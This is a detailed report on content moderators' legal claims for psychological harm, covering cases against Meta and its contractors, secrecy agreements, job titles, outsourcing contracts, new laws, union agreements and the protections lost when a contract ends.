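In 2018 Selena Scola, who had moderated content for Facebook in California through a contractor, sued Facebook, arguing that it had failed to protect moderators from psychological trauma. Others joined the suit. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims on behalf of 11,250 current and former moderators in four states.

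The settlement let moderators avoid most of the difficulties of proof, because nobody had to convince a court that work was the exclusive cause of their illness. Everyone it covered could get at least $1,000, which was meant to help pay for a medical assessment. People diagnosed with PTSD or a related condition could apply for more, up to $50,000 in some cases. But the average was about $4,600 a person before legal fees, so many of them received a fairly small payment.

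Facebook also agreed to changes at its contractors, including access to licensed counsellors and tools that muted videos or showed them in black and white. These changes would have been difficult to win from a compensation insurer, which pays benefits but doesn't change the software moderators use.

Facebook's $52 million settlement covered 11,250 moderators, whether or not they were ill, and no court found the company liable. Writers often overstate the settlement. Igartua Miró, for example, writes that Facebook was ordered to pay the money to 11,250 people who had developed PTSD or similar disorders. She also mentions a $4.3 million settlement by YouTube in a similar case. Neither payment proves that the work caused anyone's illness, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and embarrassment of a trial.

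### Claims in Ireland, Kenya and Ghana

In December 2019 Chris Gray, a former moderator in Dublin, sued Facebook and CPL, the firm that had employed him, in Ireland's High Court. Other moderators brought similar claims. An Irish claimant has to prove a recognised psychiatric illness and negligence by the defendant, but doesn't have to show that work was the only cause. They normally have to begin the claim within two years of when they knew, or should have known, that the work had injured them. That deadline is difficult for someone whose symptoms develop slowly, or whose doctor doesn't know what the job involved. Five years after Gray sued, no reported ruling in the Irish cases had decided whether Facebook or CPL was liable.

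Kenyan courts have made more progress, though mainly on whom moderators can sue. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated for Facebook in Nairobi, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, alleging that the work had given him PTSD. A larger group of moderators sued the following year. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it wasn't based there and didn't employ the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024. The judgment was important for outsourced workers, but it decided only that the cases could go ahead. The group's injuries were still allegations when IHRB described the case in 2025.

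The group's medical evidence appears strong. According to press reports in December 2024, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi examined 144 of the 185 claimants, all of whom had volunteered. He diagnosed PTSD, generalised anxiety and major depression, and 81 per cent of those he examined had severe or extremely severe symptoms of PTSD. Most had left the job at least a year earlier.

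These diagnoses can't show what proportion of Sama's moderators became ill, because people who are ill have more reason to sue. The 41 claimants the psychiatrist didn't examine may also have been healthier than those examined, or too ill to take part.

But a court doesn't need to know that proportion, because each claimant's diagnosis can support that person's own claim even if the group is unusual. Proving the cause is again the harder part. The defendants could point to lost jobs, money worries or violence in a claimant's home country, and a psychiatrist reporting for the claimants' side would have to explain why the videos mattered more. Records from before the dismissals would help.

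In April 2025, lawyers and the British campaign group Foxglove announced that they were preparing claims for moderators who had reviewed Meta's content in Accra, Ghana. The moderators complained of depression, anxiety and insomnia. They worked for Majorel, whose owner, Teleperformance, has defended its hiring and counselling there. A claim in preparation is weaker evidence than even a filed one, because the other side has not had a chance to test it.

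### New claims in Barcelona

More moderators have come forward in Barcelona since the 2024 judgment. In July 2025, 344 of them filed complaints of severe mental injury against Meta and its contractors, according to Catalan News' *Almost 350 workers ask Meta for compensation of up to €100,000* (2025). If all of them received the maximum they asked for, the companies would owe €34.4 million. (A union's later suit over mass layoffs at the site, reported by The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), is a separate matter.)

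In October 2026, a woman who had moderated content for Meta at the Barcelona site, working for Telus between 2022 and 2025, died by suicide in Lyon. *La família d'una exmoderadora de continguts de Meta que es va suïcidar* (3CatInfo, 2026), a report by the Catalan public broadcaster, says the family's lawyer stated that the extreme material had caused symptoms of post-traumatic stress and that she had taken sick leave. *La familia de una exmoderadora de Facebook que se suicidó* (Pallas, 2026) reports that her family attributes her death to the psychological harm of viewing violent content.

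*Se suicida una exmoderadora de Facebook en Barcelona que sufría estrés postraumático* (Sanchis, 2026) reported that on 8 October the family was still preparing legal action against Meta and Telus. A day later, Qué!'s *La familia de una moderadora de Facebook en Barcelona reclama hasta 500.000€* (2026) put the claim at up to €500,000. Barna News' *Family to Sue Meta Over Barcelona Moderator's Suicide* (2026) suggests that the family might join a suit by about 700 former moderators. Barna News uses AI to write its articles from other outlets' reports, so the figure of 700 needs confirming.

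The family would have to prove more than the man in the 2024 case, who needed to link a period of sick leave to his job. They would have to link the work to an illness, and the illness to her death more than a year after she left. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and the companies could ask what else had happened in that time. Records from her years at Telus could therefore be crucial. *Una exmoderadora de contenidos violentos de Facebook en Barcelona se suicida* (Solé Altimira, 2026) reports that she had attempted suicide while she worked there. If doctors recorded at the time what she was watching, their notes would be much better evidence than anything her family can reconstruct now.

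In a Spanish suit over a workplace accident or occupational disease, those responsible for safety have to prove that they took the necessary precautions. This rule would help the family with the question of fault, but only once the court accepts that the illness came from the work.

### Secrecy agreements

A secrecy agreement can weaken a claim years before the worker files it. Moderators in Ghana described being ordered to keep their job secret even from their families. Someone who obeys such an order may tell a doctor about the nightmares but not about the videos. The doctor may then ask about money or marriage, diagnose anxiety, and write a note that doesn't mention the videos, which the employer's lawyer can later quote to dispute the claim.

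Non-disclosure agreements can also limit what workers say in court filings. Scola's original complaint tried to show that the material was bad enough to cause trauma, but it left out details of her work because she feared that Facebook would use her non-disclosure agreement against her.

In most countries, a judge can order a company to produce records or a colleague to give evidence despite a secrecy agreement, and can hear sensitive details in a closed session if necessary. The Barcelona judgment describes the man's queue openly. A broad secrecy agreement therefore does most of its harm before a case reaches court, by discouraging people from speaking to a doctor, a lawyer or a former colleague.

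A moderator usually doesn't need to name a client or copy a video to get a useful medical note. Saying "I watch real killings at work for several hours a day" is enough to describe the exposure to a doctor without revealing trade secrets. A lawyer can advise on what else the moderator may disclose. Employers could remove much of the fear of speaking by stating in the nondisclosure agreement that workers may discuss their duties with doctors, lawyers, unions and inspectors.

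### Forms that mention PTSD

Some employers have asked moderators to sign a warning. In January 2020 the press reported that Accenture, an outsourcing firm, had given moderators for YouTube in Texas and for Facebook in Europe a form acknowledging that the work could harm their mental health and might even lead to PTSD.

A form like this may protect the employer by discouraging people from claiming. In a dispute over fault, the employer could also use it to show that the worker had been warned. But a warning is only one precaution. In *Un «moderador de contenidos» en internet y su salud mental*, a note on the Barcelona case for the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo, law professor López Cumbre (2024) stresses that a worker's acceptance of a risk doesn't release the employer from its duty to prevent harm.

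The form can also help the worker. An employer that has asked its staff to acknowledge a risk of PTSD can hardly argue that it didn't know the job was dangerous. But the form doesn't prove what a particular worker watched, or that the work made them ill, because the employer may give the same form to everyone on a project.

A signed warning might be most useful to a worker with a misleading title. If a "customer service representative" has signed a warning about PTSD from disturbing content, the employer has contradicted the job title in writing. The worker should keep a copy, since the employer may have the only other one. In a claim for benefits, the warning could serve some of the same purpose as the February 2019 risk assessment did in Barcelona.

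## Correcting the title and keeping protections through outsourcing

A worker can challenge a misleading job title before falling ill. But the outsourcing firm writes the title, while the client company controls the queues, the software and the price. Correcting the title improves protection only if both companies act, and either can refuse.

### Getting the work on record

Before asking for a new title, it is better for the worker to send a letter asking the employer to record their duties, using the duties test as evidence. Employers can usually choose the job titles they use, and one that puts moderators and telephone agents in the same pay grade may not want to reopen the whole grade. It has less reason to refuse a sentence such as "reviews reported videos for about six hours a shift, including graphic violence". The sentence can leave out the client's name if that is secret. A union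 can send one letter for forty people, which makes it harder for a manager to single anyone out.

The law offers limited help. A 2019 EU directive on working conditions requires employers to tell new staff the title, grade or category of their work, or to describe it briefly. An employer can comply by writing only "customer service representative". Kenya's Employment Act is stricter because the written terms must include a job description. If an employer can't produce those terms in court, it has to disprove the worker's account of them. This could help the former Teleperformance workers whose papers mention a job description that the company never sent.

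The outsourcing firm then has to assess each queue. GIZ recommends rating tasks as low, medium or high exposure, with caps, breaks and rotation for each level. If the rating applies to the queue, anyone who works on it gets the protections, including a customer service representative covering for a colleague. The firm needs the client to tell it what types of material each queue contains and how many items. A client may refuse on grounds of users' privacy or trade secrets, but monthly totals would reveal very little about either.

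The same totals can go into an exposure record that the worker takes home. One month's entry for Marta, the moderator from the earlier examples, might show 21 shifts, with 63 hours and 2,268 distressing items on a violence queue, and 84 hours and 121 distressing items on a general queue. It would contain no images, usernames or client rules.

EU law on substances that cause cancer provides a precedent. Employers must list the workers exposed to them, let each worker see their own entry and keep the list for at least 40 years. If the firm closes, the list goes to the authorities. Nobody has shown that records of exposure to disturbing videos need to be kept for 40 years, but the reason for keeping them is similar, since illness can appear after the job ends.

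An employer may resist keeping the record because it could be used as evidence against the company. In Barcelona, a job profile that put a moderator on the high-priority queue helped him win his case. Workers may have doubts too, because a future employer could ask for the record and reject people with high totals. The contract should therefore let Marta decide who sees the record, and her medical notes should stay in a separate file.

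### Putting protection in the price

Protections cost money, and a firm that includes them in its bid may lose to one that leaves them out. The client can prevent this by setting the protections before it asks for prices and requiring every bidder to list the cost of the protections separately.

Suppose the moderator from the earlier example works 220 days a year and costs the outsourcing firm €20,000 a year. The moderator's daily quota falls from 600 items to 520 to allow for an hour's break. The firm also pays for a €40 counselling session each month and sets aside €160 a year for care after the moderator leaves. If moderators stay for two years and a third of them use the service after leaving, the money set aside would cover two years of monthly sessions for each person who uses it.

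| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items a year | 132,000 | 114,400 |
| Yearly cost per moderator | €20,000 | €20,640 |
| Cost per item | 15.2 cents | 18.0 cents |

The cost per item rises by 19 per cent. Only about a fifth of the increase comes from counselling and aftercare, and the rest comes from the lower quota. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a company might find it easier to offer a counsellor than to lower the quota. A client that pays by the hour instead of by the item would cover the cost of breaks automatically.

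GIZ also wants contracts between clients and outsourcing firms to require written terms for every worker, a living wage and 30 days' notice before a long assignment ends. It recommends extra pay for high-exposure work, shown on the payslip. Like higher pay for crowdworkers, this could make the worst material harder to refuse. But a payslip that lists hazard pay would also be dated evidence that the employer considered the work hazardous, whatever the worker's job title.

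### Audits and disputes

An auditor should start from the list of people with accounts in the client's moderation tool, not from a list of job titles. If 120 people have accounts and 100 of them are on the counselling list, the auditor has 20 people to ask about. Some may be managers, and others may be customer service representatives who moderate content.

The client can make this comparison without visiting the site, though its lawyers may prefer that it didn't, because a company that finds a problem can no longer claim it didn't know. An outsourcing firm may refuse entry to outside auditors because other clients' work is visible on the same floor, but government inspectors usually don't need permission. IHRB wants governments to license and audit the local firms that supply this labour, and to fine, suspend or blacklist those that exploit people.

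Workers also need somewhere to take disputes. A Kenyan data labeller quoted by IHRB said the only option was to talk to the supervisor, which had not worked. GIZ recommends a complaints body designed with workers' representatives and run by outsiders. Either company may refuse, since it would lose the final say over costs. If they agree, the rules should set a deadline for decisions and let a worker who disputes a queue's rating move to a milder queue on full pay until the decision.

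### What the law can compel

Safety law in many countries already requires the employer to assess the work. It is harder to force the client to pay for protection or share liability. Several newer laws and proposals might help, but few can yet do much for an outsourcing firm's employees.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover outsourcing firms' employees? |
|---|---|---|
| EU supply-chain due diligence directive | Companies must comply from July 2029 | Yes, if the client is large enough |
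| France's duty of vigilance law | In force since 2017 | Yes, at large French groups and their regular suppliers |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 | Usually not |
| ILO Convention 193 | Adopted on 12 June 2026; binds only countries that ratify it | Unclear |
| Kenya's Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024 | Still before the National Assembly in July 2026 | Yes |

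The EU's due diligence directive requires very large companies to look for and deal with harm to people at their suppliers as well as their own staff. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, or foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. They also dropped a common EU rule on when victims can sue. Meta would easily be large enough, but the duty doesn't start until 2029, so moderators who need counselling in 2026 can't rely on it.

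The French law is more useful for now. It requires large French companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm at their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, so its plan has to cover subsidiaries in countries such as Kenya and Colombia. A union can demand a better plan and, after three months, ask a French court to order one. The court could order the company to deal with a risk, but the law doesn't mention job titles.

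The Platform Work Directive mainly deals with employment status. If a digital labour platform controls how someone works, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A European who rates chatbot answers on Outlier might benefit. TikTok is a social media platform, not a digital labour platform, and a Telus employee who reviews its videos in an office already has an employer. IHRB notes that the directive isn't specific to outsourced moderation. Workers also have to check their own country's law, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a government has put it into national law.

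The ILO's new convention is broader. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), it covers data labelling and content moderation that people do online through labour platforms, and gives even the self-employed a right to a safe and healthy workplace. Governments, employers and workers adopted it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it and Britain abstained. The ILO ran out of time to finish a recommendation with detailed guidance.

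Whether the convention covers outsourcing firms depends on its definition of a platform. *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), a legal analysis, explains that a platform uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate work. A lawyer could argue that a client meets this definition if its software sends videos to moderators at an outsourcing firm. The client would reply that people with ordinary office jobs aren't platform workers. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) adds that platforms can't avoid the convention by using intermediaries, and that governments must define what each is responsible for. This would help annotators whose platform hires them through another company, but not every call centre would count as a platform.

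The convention also directs governments to determine employment status from the facts of the work instead of the contract, but this rule doesn't cover job titles.

### Kenya's disputed bill

A proposed Kenyan bill would redefine "employee" and "employer" and set out what outsourcing firms owe their staff, according to the Ministry of Investments, Trade and Industry's *Explainer of the Proposed Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024). The bill would also treat remote locations as workplaces under safety law, which could help annotators who see violent material at home. The ministry said it was concerned about investment because unclear law and several court cases had led some firms to delay or reconsider coming to Kenya.

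The bill would make outsourcing firms responsible for their employees' claims, and firms could not avoid this responsibility by arguing that someone else benefited from the work, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*. A commercial lawyer told TechCabal that the liability rules might deter large outsourcing companies.

Workers have the opposite objection. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* reports that they see the bill as immunity for foreign technology companies. They became more suspicious because the bill appeared two months after the Court of Appeal ruled that moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. According to Kenyans.co.ke, the bill's sponsor, Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot, replied that the ministry had collected proposals from industry to make Kenya more attractive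 to investors.

Both descriptions could be right. A worker would know whom to sue, but if the outsourcing firm alone is responsible, the client has less reason to pay for protection. The worker could also end up suing a company with no money. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Thirty former moderators are demanding 3.6 billion shillings, or about 120 million each, from Meta and Sama, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni). If Sama were the only defendant, even a complete victory might bring them very little. Making both the client and the outsourcing firm liable would protect workers better.

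*How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reported in July that the bill had passed the Senate and reached its second reading in the National Assembly, which was due to return to it on 28 July. The bill still needed the Assembly's approval and the president's signature. In June the High Court had dismissed a challenge by 36 digital workers as premature because the bill was not yet law. Frida Mwangi, who chairs a union of gig workers, called it a good bill overall but said it overlooked people who work for outsourcing firms.

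A separate draft from 2025 would allow lawsuits in Kenya against foreign companies that aren't registered there, which could help annotators whose client has no Kenyan office. The Star's *Foreign companies without local presence to sue, be sued in Kenya* (2025) describes an online writer who lost her unpaid fees when a foreign platform closed its Kenyan business. Her lawyer had told her that she couldn't pursue a company that wasn't registered in the country.

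### What bargaining has won

Unions can get some of these protections without waiting for new laws. Teleperformance signed its global agreement with UNI in December 2022, when the company had about 440,000 staff in 88 countries. According to UNI Global Union's *UNI’s statement on Teleperformance continuing full-service content moderation* (2023), the agreement contains binding commitments to responsible moderation and set up a working group on it. UNI therefore welcomed the company's decision to resume full-service moderation.

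The first agreement in Colombia came soon afterwards. TBIJ's *Teleperformance signs ‘historic agreement’ allowing Colombian workers to unionise* reports that it guaranteed 40,000 workers the right to form a union, let organisers into workplaces and created a channel between union and management. It covered organising, so it did not itself set exposure limits or counselling hours.

Public pressure probably helped, though few groups of moderators can expect as much of it. After TBIJ and *Time* reported on TikTok moderators in Colombia in late 2022, the country's labour ministry opened an investigation, and Teleperformance's share price fell by a third in a day. The chief executive called the criticism unfair and unsubstantiated, but the company did an internal audit and signed both agreements within months.

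Little evidence shows what the agreements have changed for moderators. Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison of exposure, waiting times for counselling or sick leave. In Equidem's 2025 research, a moderator in Colombia still described handling up to 1,000 cases a shift, but IHRB doesn't name his employer. Complaints about misleading recruitment at Teleperformance's Nairobi office have surfaced since the global agreement, although the company may have hired some of those workers before it. Teleperformance and UNI could settle much of the doubt by publishing the working group's findings and the number of sites where workers have used the agreement.

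Contractors elsewhere have won more specific terms. GIZ cites a contract that the Alphabet Workers Union negotiated for people who work on Google's products through Accenture. The contract guarantees remote work and at least six weeks' severance pay, and bans invasive monitoring software. Kenya's Data Labelers Association is drafting model contracts, which could state each worker's duties and exposure. But a union usually needs recognition before it can bargain, and the Telus moderators in Türkiye have been fighting in court for recognition.

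### Could a hazard title cost people their jobs?

A hazard title itself costs almost nothing, so a firm that already protects its moderators properly would pay very little to correct a wrong title. A union that asks for the hazard title will still hear that it makes moderators expensive and speeds up their replacement. The lower quotas and extra care do cost money, but in a country that requires employers to deal with the risks of a job, a firm that saves this money by misdescribing the work is avoiding a duty it already has.

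An accurate title could also stigmatize workers. An employer who sees "high-exposure moderator" on a CV might wonder about the person's health, and someone who hopes to return to telephone work may prefer "customer service representative". No one has measured how often this happens. TaskUs attracted thousands of applicants with an accurate title, but the applicants couldn't know how later employers would react to it. The simplest solution is to keep a neutral public title and record the duties and exposure in the safety file. The worker could then choose which description goes in a reference.

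Job losses are the most serious objection because many moderators have recently lost their jobs. In Barcelona, Telus dismissed 2,062 people in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. The main unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller union, FIST, asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the dismissals and reinstate the workers. According to The Straits Times, FIST called the dismissals "retaliation" for workers exercising their rights. More than half of the dismissed workers had begun legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in, and some had complained about the psychological toll.

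Lawyers for Meta and Telus told the court that the job cuts were made for economic reasons. Meta's lawyer said its relationship with the Telus subsidiary was "purely commercial". FIST argued that Telus could have kept people on because it still offers services elsewhere in Europe. The court gave no date for its decision. If it finds that the companies retaliated, workers would have good reason to fear that they could lose their jobs for complaining. That finding would not show that an accurate job title carries the same risk, because these workers were already known as moderators.

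Sama also lost a client. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, and said it had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026), a news round-up, reports that staff got six days' notice. It adds that Meta had paused the work in March after allegations that workers had to view private footage from its smart glasses, including footage of people in bathrooms. Kenyan law normally requires a month's notice of redundancy or a month's pay instead, so the report of six days' notice may be incomplete.

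Seven months later, Sama was liquidating and blamed lawsuits. This is the best evidence that claims over working conditions can help close a firm, and it fits the ministry's statement that court cases worry investors. But Sama had also lost a large contract, and it had given at least some of its Facebook moderators an accurate title. The moderators' lawsuits allege that Sama failed to protect them. A firm that wants to avoid such claims would do better to reduce the harm than to change the job title.

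TikTok has cut jobs even though it already automates most removals. It planned to dismiss hundreds of moderators in London in 2025. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) describes cuts to trust and safety staff in Singapore in July 2026 and cites media reports of further cuts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports that about 300 jobs will go overall in Dublin, even after the company creates 320 new posts. That implies that about 620 existing posts will go. Staff who leave get a lump sum that includes a month's pay for each year of service.

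TikTok said it wanted to strengthen its global trust and safety operation and make its teams more flexible, according to InternetUA's *TikTok планує скоротити 300 працівників у європейському центрі в Дубліні* (2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) links the cuts in Ireland and Spain to AI and to platforms moving some of the work elsewhere. The companies don't mention job titles in their stated reasons.

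Automation will probably continue whatever moderators are called. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them with automated tools, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). The rest could still exceed five million videos, and people also review many videos that stay up. Moderators who lose their jobs to automation may also lose their counselling.

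Relocation is easier to influence. If protections apply only in Barcelona, a client can save money by moving the queue elsewhere, but it saves less if its contracts require the same exposure limits and counselling everywhere. Wages would still differ, so some clients would move the work anyway.

The opposite objection, that a new title may change nothing, is a good one, since moderators with accurate titles at Sama and Telus have complained of poor support. A union with limited bargaining power should prioritize a lower quota or a paid break over a new title, and accept a written description of duties if the employer won't change the title.

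### When the contract ends

These protections can disappear within a few weeks when a contract ends. The client closes the moderators' accounts, the outsourcing firm gives up the office, and the counsellor's contract may end too. When Sama announced its redundancies in April, it promised counselling and help with the transition, and said it would continue its data annotation work, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. It is unclear who will provide that counselling or keep the workers' records once the company no longer exists.

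When an outsourcing firm is liquidated, the liquidator sells its assets to pay creditors, and a promise of future therapy may be worth little. The client should therefore pay each month, from the start, into an aftercare fund held outside the firm. At €320 per departing worker, the figure used in the earlier price example, care for the 1,108 workers Sama made redundant would cost about €355,000. Therapists' fees in Nairobi would change the total, but a client the size of Meta could easily afford it.

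Kenyan law requires employers to keep an employee's written terms for five years after the job ends, but those terms may not record which queues the employee worked on or their exposure to disturbing material. The contract between the client and the outsourcing firm should name an independent body to hold the risk assessments and exposure records if the firm closes, and say how long workers can request them. The client should also keep its tool logs for that period, with users' details removed.

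A worker's exposure history also matters at her next employer. When a moderator moves to another firm to work on the same kind of queue, the new firm may have no record of the violent videos she has already seen. If she had her own record, she could use it to ask to start on milder work, though she should be free not to show it.

Better contracts would come too late for former Sama workers. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, has called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing in Kenya. In the meantime, former workers should ask both Sama's liquidator and Meta for their personal data, including job descriptions, queue assignments and tool logs, and anyone with a claim should find out the deadline for registering as a creditor. Workers elsewhere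 should request the same data before their last day, while the personnel office can still answer.
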